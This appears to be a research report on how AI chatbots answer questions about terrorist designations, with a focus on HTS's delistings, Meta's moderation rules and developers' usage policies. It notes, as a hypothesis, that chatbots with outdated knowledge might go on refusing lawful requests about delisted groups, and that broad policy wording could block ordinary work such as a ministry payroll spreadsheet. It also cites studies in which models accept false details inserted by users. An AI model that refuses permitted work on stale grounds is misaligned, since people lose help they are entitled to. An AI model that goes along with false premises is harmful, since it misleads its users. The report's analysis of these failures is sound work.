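The first two types make up 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that retrieval was the main problem, since the chatbots almost always gave the right answer once they had the right source. But they acknowledged that writing queries and choosing sources depend partly on the model, so a better search engine wouldn't fix all of these errors. The shares are also uncertain, because the three models' classifications all matched in only 54.5% of cases. Errors about time probably make up more than 1.8% of the total, since many of them ended up in the "related but different source" category.

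The test was easier than real use. Each question stated the day's date and offered five possible answers, and the BBC is a prominent source that search engines cover well. When the researchers removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Each question also had a single answer that one article could supply, whereas a question about HTS can require checking several lists.

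Suzgun and colleagues also inserted false details into some questions. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%. ChatGPT made the opposite mistake when it denied the attack on Caracas, so making chatbots generally more skeptical of users, or more trusting, would fix one problem but worsen the other.

### When a page contradicts stored knowledge

Three days after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Reuters asked Meta AI who the president was. The chatbot named Joe Biden, even though it went on to say that, according to the latest information, Trump had been sworn in on 20 January (Paul, 2025, *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot’s confusion*).

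Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested such conflicts with 450 facts, for example who directed a film. Each test gave a model a sentence containing a false answer and then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the conversation already included the model's own earlier answer, the rates fell to 85% and 84%.

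After a delisting, the new page is correct, so it would help if models followed it readily. But the result suggests that a chatbot is less likely to use the page if it answers from stored knowledge before searching. Models also held on to well-known facts more often. In the tests that included an earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the new text for 85% of obscure facts but only 54% of famous ones. An outdated answer about HTS may therefore be harder to correct than one about a little-known group.

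A developer can reduce this problem with instructions. When instructed to rely only on the document, the five models in the study followed it nearly every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Facts that change may be especially hard to correct. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes experiments in which retrieved text changed models' answers less often for facts that vary over time than for fixed ones. Jeripity Venkata found that how often people had edited a fact's entry in Wikidata made no difference, but that study mostly used stable facts about films and books, and a designation is more like the changing facts Augenstein describes. Augenstein also notes that conflicts with stored knowledge are much rarer in real search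 results than in artificial tests. But if a group has left a list since the model's cutoff, any correct and current page will conflict with the model's stored knowledge.

The retrieved pages can also contradict one another. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that a model often repeats an outdated text even when the correction is in the same input. The model is more likely to use a correction that names the question at issue. By that logic, an official notice that mentions only "al-Nusrah Front" could affect an answer about HTS less than an old article with "HTS" in every paragraph. A model that goes by how often a claim appears will also wrongly favor nine old articles over one newer official notice.

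A link in an answer doesn't prove that the information came from the linked page. Amani and colleagues broke chatbots' answers into claims and found that at least 15% to 20% had no support in any page the search had returned. These claims probably came from stored knowledge, and they scored lowest for accuracy. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. An answer about HTS could therefore link to a recent article on Syria and still take the group's legal status from old training data.

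### Which sources settle a designation

Only the body that keeps a list can settle whether a group is on it. Most of these bodies publish a current list and a dated record of each change, often in an official gazette.

| List | Where to find the current list | Where to find the changes | What these sources don't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US FTO | State Department website | Federal Register | Whether the group is an SDGT |
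| US SDGT | OFAC's online sanctions search | OFAC's notices of recent actions | Whether the group is an FTO |
| UN 1267 | The sanctions committee's web page | UN press releases | Whether any country lists the group itself |
| British proscription | The Home Office's main guidance page | Orders laid before Parliament | Whether Britain freezes the group's assets |
| Canadian Criminal Code | Public Safety Canada website | Canada Gazette | Whether other Canadian sanctions apply |

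It is best to check both gazette notices and current lists. A gazette notice proves that a status changed on a certain date, but not that it has stayed the same since. The notice that removed the Houthis from the FTO list in February 2021 is still an accurate record, although the group is back on the list. A current list usually doesn't show which groups were on it a year ago.

News articles and encyclopedias can help a chatbot find the official page, but they can't replace it. The articles that overlooked the SDGT listing in July 2025 came from professional journalists and think tanks.

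#### Pages with no date or the wrong date

An undated page that describes HTS as "a designated terrorist organization" could have been written in 2018 or last week. The present tense makes it look current, and nothing in the text would lead a model to prefer a newer source.

The date shown on a web page isn't always the date of publication. The tuenews article about Assad has 9 August 2026 at the top, but its reference number, tun25110201, suggests that it is from November 2025. An Indian news site's copy of the Reuters report on Meta AI has 28 March 2026 above a story from January 2025. Websites often print the current date at the top of every page, and a search tool that reduces a page to plain text can make that date look like the publication date. For an old article about HTS, this would make an expired listing look current. It is safer to look for the date of the official act in the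 text.

#### A correct page about the wrong list

Suzgun and colleagues use the term "scope mismatch" for one type of error caused by a related but different source. The chatbot finds a page on the right subject but with the wrong coverage, such as one that gives a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. A chatbot makes the same kind of error when it answers a general question about a group's status from a page about only one list.

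A group counts as US-designated if it is on either of the two main lists, that is, if S(g, FTO, t) = 1 or S(g, SDGT, t) = 1. One current page that shows the group on either list is enough for a "yes". A "no" requires checking both lists, because absence from one is no evidence about the other.

A correct "no" therefore takes more work than a correct "yes", and the work grows with the number of lists. Suppose a chatbot has a 95% chance of finding the right status on any one list, and its errors are independent. It would get both US lists right 90% of the time (0.95²), but all five lists in the table only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the person needs to know about only one country, the chatbot could skip most of these lookups by asking which one. If it can confirm only one list, it can still give an accurate answer by naming that list and the date of the page it used.

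## How platform and developer rules depend on terrorist lists

Social media companies and AI developers forbid people to use their products to support terrorist groups, so they need a way to decide which groups count. When they rely on a government list, outdated information about a group's status can cause a chatbot to give a wrong answer or refuse a lawful request, or a platform to delete a news post.

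### Rules by list, by example and by conduct

Companies write these rules in three ways and often mix them. A list rule covers the groups on an official list. An example rule names a few groups, or gives sample requests about them, and relies on a reviewer or a model to treat similar cases the same way. A conduct rule describes behavior, such as organizing attacks on civilians, and covers any group that behaves that way.

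A rule that applies to the groups currently on a terrorist list stays current as long as somebody checks the list. But a model that follows the rule from stored knowledge can only use the list as it stood at its training cutoff, so it would keep applying the rule to groups delisted since then and would miss newly listed ones.

Even if a company keeps its rule up to date with a terrorist list, the rule still depends on the government's reasons for listing a group, which may have little to do with what the group is doing. A company that relied only on the FTO list would have added the Houthis in January 2021 and removed them four weeks later, though they had not stopped fighting.

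An example in a developer's rules goes out of date when the designation it cites changes, and only someone who rereads it will notice. Suppose a developer's guidelines include a sample answer in which a model declines to write a recruitment poster for HTS because the US designates HTS as a terrorist organization. That reason has been false since 24 August 2026. There may still be grounds to refuse the poster, but a model trained on the sample has learned an outdated fact along with the rule. A developer could use ISIS instead, since no government seems likely to delist it, but ISIS is the easiest case and gives a model little guidance on a group that has taken over a government.

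A conduct rule doesn't change when a government edits a list, but applying it requires knowledge of what a group is doing, and that knowledge also goes out of date. A model with a November 2024 cutoff would still describe HTS as an army at war with Assad. A conduct rule also has no built-in way to stop applying to a group. The US immigration law that covered the ANC was a rule of this kind, and exempting the party took an Act of Congress.

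### Meta's top tier and a link to Wikipedia

Meta has the best-documented rule that depends on terrorist lists. Its reviewers and automated systems used the rule to decide which posts stayed up on Facebook and Instagram, so the case is not evidence of how a language model would judge a group by itself.

Most public information about the rule comes from the Oversight Board's *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025). The Board hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions. Its rulings on particular posts bind Meta, but its recommendations don't.

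Meta's Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy has two tiers, with the strictest enforcement for Tier 1. Tier 1 includes every person and group the US has designated as an FTO or an SDGT. Meta also adds others based on their conduct, if it judges that they cause serious harm, for example by organizing violence against civilians. HTS and al-Sharaa were both in Tier 1 in late 2024.

Meta bars users from glorifying, supporting or representing a Tier 1 group. "Support" includes passing on the group's official communications, which Meta calls channeling. Meta makes an exception for social and political discussion, but removes the post if the user hasn't made that purpose clear. The public policy mentions news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. The internal guidance for reviewers lists twelve permitted categories, including elections, ceasefires, humanitarian relief and satire.

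Meta sometimes removed posts that its own policy allowed. In December 2024 a Facebook user in Macedonia posted about Assad's flight to Moscow, and someone commented in Bulgarian that HTS were "Islamists from Al-Qaeda". A third user replied that HTS was one of the groups that had driven Assad out, and linked to its Wikipedia article. Meta removed the reply. According to the Oversight Board's *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, the user said in their appeal that they condemned HTS and had shared the link for information. Meta restored the reply only after the Board raised the case. Meta admitted the error in its own *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (2025) but didn't explain how it had happened.

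The mistake came from treating a mention of a listed group as support for it, not from an outdated list, since the US still listed HTS at the time. One case can't show how often this happens, and Meta hasn't published figures that would. The Oversight Board had asked for public error rates by country and language, but Meta offered to share an overview with the Board confidentially. In late 2022, Meta reported that its system for finding wrongly removed posts was reversing several times as many decisions as before. Without an error rate, the increase could reflect better checking, more mistakes or both.

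### Two speeches from the offensive against Assad

The Board's longer decision, published on 2 October 2025, concerns two posts from the offensive that overthrew Assad. On 28 November 2024 a self-described journalist in Syria posted a video of a speech by an HTS commander, Abu Zubair al-Shami. Al-Shami announced a new phase of the revolution, urged his fighters to "attack your enemies and suffocate them", and told Assad's soldiers that they could flee, defect or die. Meta removed the video within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views.

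On 7 December, the day before Damascus fell, someone who ran a public page posted a photograph of al-Sharaa with part of a speech he had given that day. In the speech, al-Sharaa congratulated his fighters on freeing prisoners and told them to "not waste a single bullet except in the chests of your enemy". An automated system caught the post within minutes.

Meta gave both users a severe strike, barred them from broadcasting live and made their pages less visible. It rejected their appeals. The journalist's caption had identified the speaker and used the offensive's hashtags, but Meta didn't accept the post as news reporting, because HTS appeared to have made the video and the caption added nothing to it.

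The Oversight Board agreed with Meta that both posts broke its policies on dangerous organizations and on violence and incitement. A majority still ordered Meta to restore them under its newsworthiness allowance, an exception for rule-breaking posts of high public interest. Meta granted only 32 such allowances in the year to June 2024, and none in the months before Assad's fall.

The majority's main reason was that Syrians under Assad had few other ways to follow the war. The government controlled the traditional media and arrested people who criticized it online. Many Syrians depended on social media to find out whether the fighting was approaching, and from these speeches they learned that an offensive had begun, that cities had changed hands and that HTS was heading for Damascus. The majority thought the posts were unlikely to cause further violence, because the speakers were addressing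 HTS fighters and the people who shared the speeches were bystanders. It also thought that people in a police state may have good reason to write short captions.

The minority saw the posts as orders to kill from senior leaders of a group with a recent record of serious abuses, shared by users without comment. It thought the posts contained almost nothing that would help civilians stay safe, and that people could find more objective updates elsewhere on social media. The Board had favored removing comparable material from the wars in Sudan and Ethiopia. The minority also feared that if third parties could freely repost a listed group's threats, the group would in effect have a presence on Facebook.

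The majority's argument is stronger for the photograph, which could have warned a resident of Damascus that HTS meant to enter the city, than for the video, which was mostly exhortation. But neither side had evidence of what civilians did with such posts. The video's almost 5,000 views in 15 minutes show that people were interested, but they don't establish that anyone used it to decide whether to leave home.

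Delisting HTS earlier would not have kept either post up, because Meta's policy against calls for violence would still have applied. That policy favors one side of a conflict when only the other side is on a terrorist list. Meta allows some calls for violence against listed groups but none against regular armies, regardless of what those armies have done. Assad's supporters could therefore post threats against HTS that HTS supporters could not post against Assad's forces.

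The user who posted the photograph asked why Meta allowed pictures of Assad but not of al-Sharaa. The wording of Tier 1 partly explains the difference. Syria had been on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism since 1979, but Tier 1 refers only to the FTO and SDGT lists.

### The unpublished exception for al-Sharaa

Once al-Sharaa became interim president, his official statements counted as communications from a listed terrorist under Meta's rule. On 25 February 2025 Meta told its reviewers to let people share what he said as president. On 20 May it extended the exception to other posts about him, including favorable ones. It made no similar exception for his ministers, and it kept removing praise of HTS, the group he had led.

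Meta announced neither change. Users could learn of the February guidance only from the Oversight Board's announcement of the two cases on 13 May, eleven weeks after reviewers began applying it. The Board found that this lack of notice failed the human rights requirement of legality, which means that people must be able to find out the rules on what they may say. It objected on the same ground to Meta's list of banned groups, which Meta doesn't publish. Meta agreed in June 2024 to at least link its policy to the public US lists, but it had not done so by October 2025.

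The table compares Meta's changes with the official ones.

| Date | US status | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | HTS is an FTO and an SDGT. Al-Sharaa is an SDGT. | Both are in Tier 1. |
| 25 February 2025 | No change | Users may share al-Sharaa's official statements as president. |
| 20 May 2025 | No change | Users may also refer to him favorably. |
| 8 July 2025 | HTS is no longer an FTO but is still an SDGT. | HTS stays in Tier 1. By October, Meta is considering its removal. |
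| November 2025 | The US decides to remove al-Sharaa from the SDGT list. | Unclear |
| 24 August 2026 | HTS is no longer an SDGT. | Unclear |

Meta relaxed its treatment of al-Sharaa more than eight months before the US delisted him, so a company whose rules depend on a terrorist list can make exceptions before the list changes. The exception was sensible, but a Syrian who wanted to share the president's speech in March 2025 had no way of knowing that Meta now allowed it.

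It is unclear whether Meta has removed HTS from Tier 1 since then. In its decision, the Board notes the FTO revocation and the remaining UN and national listings, but doesn't mention that HTS was still an SDGT. Under Meta's wording, that designation was enough to keep HTS in Tier 1 in October 2025, whatever the company concluded about the group's conduct. The US lifted the designation in August 2026, so if HTS is still in Tier 1, it is because Meta has chosen to keep it there.

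The last US listing also mattered more under Meta's rule than it did to many businesses. According to Al-Monitor's *US lifts Syria's terror designation after 47 years* (2026), the SDGT designation had little practical effect by the end, because US waivers and licenses already permitted dealings with the Syrian government. But a license doesn't take a name off the list, and Meta's Tier 1 depends on whether the name is listed.

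The Board asked Meta to add options to its crisis protocol, such as suspending during a war the ban on sharing information from listed groups, and to announce when it uses them. It asked for a study of how the ban on channeling affects civilians, based on a proper sample of removed posts. It also asked Meta to explain how it had considered the laws of war in its policies over the previous five years.

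In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (last updated 2 December 2025), Meta agreed to restore the two posts and to assess whether the crisis options were feasible. It promised some details about the laws of war in its next human rights report. It described the study as "implementing in part", though it planned no formal research and would only gather views from outside experts and others affected. This description is generous because the Board had asked for measurements. Without them, it will be hard to settle the disagreement between the majority and the minority about what civilians gained from such posts.

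### What AI developers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, forbids using them to promote terrorism or to provide material support to organizations or individuals "associated with violent extremism, terrorism, or hateful behavior". It doesn't name any terrorist list or group, or define "material support". The phrase "associated with" is also much broader than "designated as".

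OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version prohibits any use of them to facilitate terrorism or other severe harms, such as genocide and the creation of nuclear weapons. It also bars models from contributing to extremist agendas that promote violence.

Conduct rules like these work well for a request to plan a bombing, where the group's identity hardly matters. They are less helpful when a request is harmless in itself and only the recipient could make it a problem. Suppose a Syrian ministry with many former HTS members wants a payroll spreadsheet. Anthropic's policy, read literally, could cover that ministry for as long as it employs them. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this, but the policy doesn't specify when an association ends.

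The wording could also miss groups that a list would catch. The Juárez Cartel and Los Viagras have been FTOs since July 2026, but they are criminal businesses, and someone judging them by conduct alone might not consider them terrorists or extremists. Other parts of Anthropic's policy, such as the ban on selling illegal drugs, would cover much of what they do.

### How the lists come back in through the law

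A company's rules for AI models can depend on terrorist lists without mentioning them. Anthropic forbids users to break the laws of their own jurisdiction. OpenAI tells its models to refuse help with illicit behavior, and users can't override that rule. Sending money to a listed group can be a crime, so a model needs the group's current status to apply either rule to a payment. If an aid worker asks how to pay a local armed group's office, the request might be for ordinary bookkeeping help in one year and for help with a crime in another, because the group's listing has changed.

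The law also depends on where the user is. In September 2025, inviting support for HTS in a leaflet was a crime in Britain, which still banned the group. In the US, the same leaflet was lawful if the author had written it independently of HTS. A chatbot often can't tell which law applies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with an answer.

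Both companies have rules about legal advice that limit the damage from such errors. OpenAI wants its models to provide legal information without definitive advice, and to add a short disclaimer. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review any recommendation about someone's legal liability before the person it concerns relies on it, but exempts general explanations of what a law says. If a charity built an assistant on Claude to tell its staff which payments they could lawfully make, a lawyer or someone similarly qualified would have to check the advice. The answer to "Is HTS on the US list?" seems to be exempt, although the advice about payments depends on it.

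Anthropic's policy sets rules for customers and doesn't describe how Claude answers. The company enforces it by monitoring use and automatically blocking some outputs, and it notes that a block doesn't in itself mean the user broke a rule. This matters for people who work on armed groups, because a historian may type many of the same names as a recruiter.

### Contested groups and dated knowledge

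Under the Model Spec, a model should rely on evidence from reliable sources when answering factual questions. On moral questions, it should generally present the relevant laws, norms and viewpoints without taking a side, but it should clearly condemn fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery. On controversial subjects, it should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a source.

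Many people would call "terrorist" subjective. By that standard, "the UN listed HTS until February 2026" is better than "HTS was a terrorist group" because it names the body that made the judgment, and it is also easier to check. But a model that has learned to attribute the label will just as readily write the outdated "the UN lists HTS", and the attribution makes that claim look well sourced.

These instructions are defaults, so a company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model can override them, for example by telling it to call HTS a terrorist organization in every answer. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI doesn't allow outside developers to add biases or omissions that would undermine users' ability to form their own opinions.

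The October 2025 version also recommends that models express uncertainty to reduce the harm from mistakes, and it includes the knowledge cutoff among the facts that a model can normally share with users. Knowing the cutoff helps only a user who suspects that a group's status might have changed.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further update on 18 August 2026, which added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Why does the US still list HTS?" has had a false premise since 24 August. A model can apply the new guidance to this question only if it can find out that the premise is false.

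### From a revised rule to a changed model

Changing a published rule doesn't immediately change how a model behaves. OpenAI says it usually writes the Spec for behavior it expects within the next three months, and that training may lag behind an update. Training can also produce unintended behavior, and it can't cover every situation that arises in use. A model might therefore keep refusing requests about a delisted group after its developer has corrected the guidelines.

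The Spec may go months without a revision. OpenAI's release notes show none between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, and HTS left the UN list during that time. If the August version had included a sample answer that described HTS as an SDGT, the answer would have been out of date six days later. OpenAI deliberately uses few examples and often picks hard ones near the line between what a model should and shouldn't do. A change in an armed group's status is most likely to matter in those hard cases.

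Some of a developer's rules may not be public. OpenAI notes that the published Spec may leave out details, and that models should keep some internal policies confidential. Those policies could include a list of banned groups without users being able to know. OpenAI does commit to being open about significant changes in how ChatGPT behaves, including changes made because of local laws. That commitment would probably cover an exception like Meta's for al-Sharaa.

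A developer that wants a rule based on terrorist lists can keep it current without retraining the model. Separate software could download the official lists each day, check the names in a request against them and add the result to the model's input. The software would need to recognize aliases. Britain, for example, banned HTS for eight years as another name for al-Qaeda. The developer would also have to choose which countries' lists to check. Meta chose two American lists and applied them to users in Syria and Macedonia.

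## What a designation does and does not say about legitimacy

A developer can use a terrorist list to check which payments are illegal, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a group "is terrorist" often also wants to know whether the group is in the wrong. Changes to a list don't settle that question. Britain, for example, lifted its ban on HTS mainly for reasons of national interest, which aren't evidence about how the group treated civilians.

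### Cause, conduct and authority

Whether an armed group's cause is just, how it treats civilians and whether it has the authority to fight or rule are separate questions. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that an army can fight for a just cause by criminal means, or fight a war of aggression while keeping to the rules of war.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* applied these ideas to a real conflict. South Africa's parliament created the Commission in 1995 to investigate killings, torture and other abuses by every side between 1960 and 1994. The Commission judged a decision to take up arms by whether the cause was just and whether force was a last resort. It judged conduct by whether the force served a legitimate military purpose and whether fighters spared civilians and wounded or captured soldiers.

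It is harder to settle whether rebels have the authority to wage war. Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that only a sovereign could wage a just war, which would condemn almost any rebellion. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people may resist a ruler who persistently violates their rights, because that ruler has forfeited the authority to govern. Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is narrower, treating a rebellion as an international war if a people is fighting colonial domination, foreign occupation or a racist regime. That description fits the struggle against apartheid but not the Syrian war against Assad, although Locke's argument could justify both.

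Authority to rule raises further problems. The ANC won an election in 1994, while al-Sharaa won a war, after which the commanders of the victorious factions named him interim president.

A designation gives only partial information about a group's conduct and doesn't establish that the group has attacked civilians. The US definition of "terrorist activity" includes using guns or explosives to endanger people, with no exception for attacks on soldiers. In *R v Gul* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the British definition of terrorism also covers insurgents' attacks on armed forces. The laws of war don't prohibit rebels from attacking soldiers, though a government can still prosecute them under its own law.

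### Following the official lists

A developer could have its models call a group terrorist if and only if the relevant government lists it. The lists are public, a named official is responsible for each decision, and courts can often review it. This approach also avoids imposing the political opinions of the developer's staff on millions of users. An aid worker who wants to know whether a payment is lawful needs an answer based on the government's list.

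Terrorist lists are a poor guide to the legitimacy of both the ANC and HTS. The United States never designated the ANC a Foreign Terrorist Organization, and when Congress lifted an immigration bar in 2008, it did not judge any of the ANC's bombings. HTS stayed on the UN list for about four months after Britain removed it from its own, so if listing settled legitimacy, HTS would have been both legitimate and illegitimate during those months.

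The timing of the HTS removals also shows that they depended little on the conduct of Syria's new government, whose forces took part in two waves of mass killing in 2025. UN investigators reported on both.

| Date | Killings and UN findings | Removal of HTS from a list |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 1,400 people die in violence on the coast. | |
| 8 July 2025 | | US FTO list |
| 14–19 July 2025 | At least 1,707 people die in the southern province of Sweida. | |
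| August 2025 | The UN inquiry finds that war crimes were likely on the coast. | |
| October 2025 | | British list |
| 27 February 2026 | | UN 1267 list |
| 27 March 2026 | The UN inquiry finds possible war crimes in Sweida. | |
| 24 August 2026 | | US SDGT list |

Governments could know about the killings and still think that lifting sanctions would give Syria a better chance of building courts and a disciplined army. That diplomatic judgment about the future doesn't imply that al-Nusra's bombings in 2012 were excusable or that the security forces behaved acceptably in 2025.

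### Judging conduct by the laws of war

Another approach is to ignore the lists and judge a group by what it has done to civilians and prisoners, whatever its cause. Its main attraction is that people who disagree about a war's causes can still apply the same rules to both sides. Human Rights Watch (1998) took this position on the ANC, rejecting the idea that a movement deserves "a lower standard of scrutiny" because it is fighting an oppressive system.

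By this standard the ANC's record is mixed. Its armed wing, Umkhonto we Sizwe (MK), fought from 1961 until the ANC suspended the armed struggle in August 1990. In a 1980 declaration to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the ANC promised to follow humanitarian law. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the ANC had "in the main" kept this promise, and that the other main parties, the state and the rival Pan Africanist Congress, had made no such commitment. The ANC's leaders told fighters to abandon their landmine campaign once it became clear that the mines were killing civilians.

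The Truth and Reconciliation Commission nevertheless held the ANC responsible for gross human rights violations. It cited the 1983 Church Street bombing of the air force headquarters, which killed and injured civilians, and the 1985 bombing of a shopping center in Amanzimtoti, which it considered an unplanned operation outside official policy. Landmines in the northern and eastern Transvaal killed farm workers and children between 1985 and 1987. MK also killed people it regarded as informers or collaborators. Although the ANC had no policy of targeting civilians, MK's operations killed more civilians than members of the security forces.

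Thabo Mbeki, then South Africa's deputy president, told parliament in 1999 that the logic of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission would turn every irregular war of liberation into a gross violation of human rights. He had a point about the definition, because the Commission counted any killing of a civilian as a gross violation, even when the victim was a bystander caught in crossfire. The laws of war allow an attack on a military target even if the attacker expects some civilian deaths, as long as these are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Cherry (2000), in *'Just war' and 'Just means'*, defends the Commission's findings but concedes that its approach may not have been "strictly correct" in international law.

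Mbeki's objection is reasonable for Church Street, where the target was military, but much weaker for a shopping center. It also doesn't apply to the torture and execution of suspected agents and mutineers in the ANC's camps abroad, which Cherry lists among the Commission's main findings.

The violence on Syria's coast began on 6 March 2025 with an attack by what the UN Syria Commission of Inquiry calls "remnants" of the former government's forces. Hundreds of civilians died within days. *UN commission finds violence against Syria Alawites likely included 'war crimes'* reports that the inquiry documented systematic violence by government forces and allied groups, mainly against the Alawite minority, the Assad family's sect. The BBC's *War crimes likely committed in Syria coastal violence, UN says* reports that fighters linked to the old regime probably committed war crimes too, and that the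 investigators found no evidence that the authorities in Damascus had ordered the attacks.

The findings on Sweida implicate the state more directly. The Straits Times' *UN says 1,700 killed in Syria’s Suweida violence, cites possible war crimes* describes three phases of violence. Government forces and allied tribal fighters first killed, tortured and robbed mainly Druze civilians. Druze armed groups then took revenge on Bedouin communities and drove nearly all Bedouins out of the areas they controlled. Finally, thousands of tribal fighters advanced into the province and burned homes in dozens of villages. The UN inquiry concluded that the tribal fighters in the first phase were under the government forces' effective control, which makes the state responsible for what they did.

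Syria's government didn't deny that its forces had committed abuses. Its own committee counted 1,760 deaths and said the authorities had arrested many of the soldiers and officials involved. The foreign ministry promised to hold all those responsible accountable "without exception", according to AP's *UN report calls on Syria to investigate abuses during deadly clashes* (2026). The UN investigators called for inquiries up the chain of command, not just the arrest of people who had filmed their own crimes.

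Since then, the government has set up national bodies for transitional justice and missing persons, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Syria*. Syria's state news agency reported that in September 2026 the inquiry welcomed progress on reconstruction but stressed accountability (Deeb, 2026, *UN Syria Commission welcomes reconstruction progress, stresses accountability*).

The South African commissioners held the ANC accountable for violence by supporters outside its command because it had created a climate in which those supporters thought such acts were legitimate. If the same standard applies to Syria's leaders, the lack of an order from Damascus doesn't clear them of responsibility for the killings on the coast.

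Judging armed groups by their conduct has practical drawbacks. Reliable findings arrive late. The UN published its report on Sweida eight months after the killings, and until then a chatbot would have had mostly partisan claims to rely on. The laws of war also don't specify how many crimes make a whole organization illegitimate. Nearly every army in a long war commits some, and few people would call all those armies terrorist.

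### Judging by cause and authority

ANC leaders thought a verdict based on conduct alone left out what mattered most. In Cherry's account, they accused the Commission of drawing a "moral equivalence" between people who fought apartheid and people who defended it. Abobbaker Ismail, MK's head of special operations, told an amnesty hearing that the Allies had bombed whole cities to defeat the Nazis and nobody had put them on trial.

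The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives a more careful version of this argument in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong even when they kill only enemy soldiers. His argument supports the ANC's claim that the two sides were not morally equal, but it doesn't justify killing civilians for a just cause. McMahan also thinks the law of war should generally keep the same rules for both sides, because each side believes it is in the right.

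The Truth and Reconciliation Commission agreed with the ANC about the cause. It endorsed the view that apartheid was a crime against humanity and wrote that those who upheld the system "cannot be morally equated" with those who opposed it. The Commission was less certain that force had been a last resort, which the former ruling National Party and others disputed, but it noted decades of nonviolent attempts at change. It also described the ANC as an internationally recognized liberation movement, which gave the ANC a better claim to authority than most rebel groups have.

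The ANC went further in October 1998, when it asked a court to stop publication of the report. It argued that South Africa's liberation struggle might have failed if the laws of war had bound it. This would be a serious objection if true, since rules that only strong armies can follow would protect oppressive governments. But the ANC had accepted those rules voluntarily. It also described the Amanzimtoti bombing as an aberration from its policy, so it could hardly claim that victory required it.

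Apartheid is an unusually easy case because four former National Party ministers told the Commission that it had no moral basis. In most wars, both sides sincerely believe their cause is just, and many white South Africans had believed they were fighting communism. A model that judged causes would have to choose between such beliefs, and its answers would depend on the political theory its developer preferred.

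Legitimacy is harder to judge in Syria's case. Many people who reject HTS's ideology thought that overthrowing Assad was justified. But al-Nusra, as part of al-Qaeda, had aims beyond removing him. Overthrowing Assad also can't justify killing Druze civilians seven months after he had fled. Most governments now deal with al-Sharaa as Syria's president, while armed Druze factions backed by Israel run part of Sweida. International recognition matters for treaties and embassies, but it doesn't establish that people accept their government's rule.

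Some chatbots already refer to lawful authority when they condemn violence. *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* put 13 questions about jihad and jihadism to 13 general-purpose AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. All of them rejected jihadism, citing harm to civilians, the lack of lawful authority and conflict with international norms. They also opposed armed action by non-state groups. Applied consistently, this principle would mean condemning MK for fighting at all, whatever it attacked. The survey didn't test whether the systems would apply it that way, because its questions were about religious doctrine rather than particular armed groups.

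### Attributing the word "terrorist"

News organizations have faced this problem for decades, and several avoid deciding for themselves whether the label applies. Reuters tells its journalists not to call specific people, groups or events terrorist without attribution. The Associated Press uses the word for particular groups and actions only in quotations or with attribution to authorities or others, because it believes the term has become politicized and that describing what happened is more precise. In its editorial guidelines, the BBC also advises journalists to describe the act and to prefer specific words such as "bomber" or "gunman".

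A sentence that attributes the terrorist label to those who apply it can be accurate for readers on both sides of a conflict. Critics find attribution evasive when the facts are clear. In October 2023, British ministers attacked the BBC for not calling Hamas terrorist after its massacre of civilians in Israel. The BBC kept its rule against using the label in its own voice, but began describing Hamas as a group that the British government and others had proscribed as terrorist. That wording is informative, but it will go out of date if those governments lift their bans.

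Attribution can also leave out the most important information, which is what the group did. A reader would learn nothing about the Church Street bombing from a report stating only that Pretoria called the ANC terrorist and its supporters called it a liberation movement. A complete list of HTS's current designations would be short and would omit the killings in Sweida. The agencies' rules work only if the journalist also describes the acts, as the rules require.

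### The dispute over Hezbollah

On 17 April 2026 the Media Research Center, a conservative American media watchdog, asked seven chatbots, "Is Hezbollah a terrorist group? Yes or no?" Hezbollah is an Iran-backed Lebanese Shia armed movement and political party. ChatGPT, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI and Perplexity answered yes, though Meta AI added that the answer depends on who is asked. Claude replied that "there’s genuine international disagreement on this". Gemini replied that it depends on the government or international body, because no single global definition exists.

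The Media Research Center accused Claude and Gemini of "carrying water for Hezbollah", and it had some good arguments. The question was yes-or-no, and under US law the answer was yes. Many people blame Hezbollah for the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut, which killed 241 American service members. Grok cited that attack, along with the bombings of a Jewish center in Argentina in 1994 and a bus in Bulgaria in 2012. According to the Media Research Center, Gemini mentioned rocket attacks on Israeli civilians but Claude didn't. Telling readers only that governments disagree doesn't help them judge which government has the better case.

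Claude and Gemini were nevertheless right that the designation varies. In 2013 the European Union listed only Hezbollah's military wing, while the United States lists the whole organization. Hezbollah also has members in Lebanon's parliament, so "terrorist group" is at best an incomplete description. Claude's answer separated the legal classification from the value judgment about which activities define the group. Both are hard to give properly in a yes-or-no answer.

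The Media Research Center also complained that the two chatbots were not aligned with "American foreign policy", which is a different demand from accuracy. A chatbot that followed US policy on HTS would have had to stop calling it terrorist on 24 August 2026, even though the group's past had not changed. The charge that Claude left out Hezbollah's attacks on civilians is more persuasive, because those attacks matter whichever government the user trusts.

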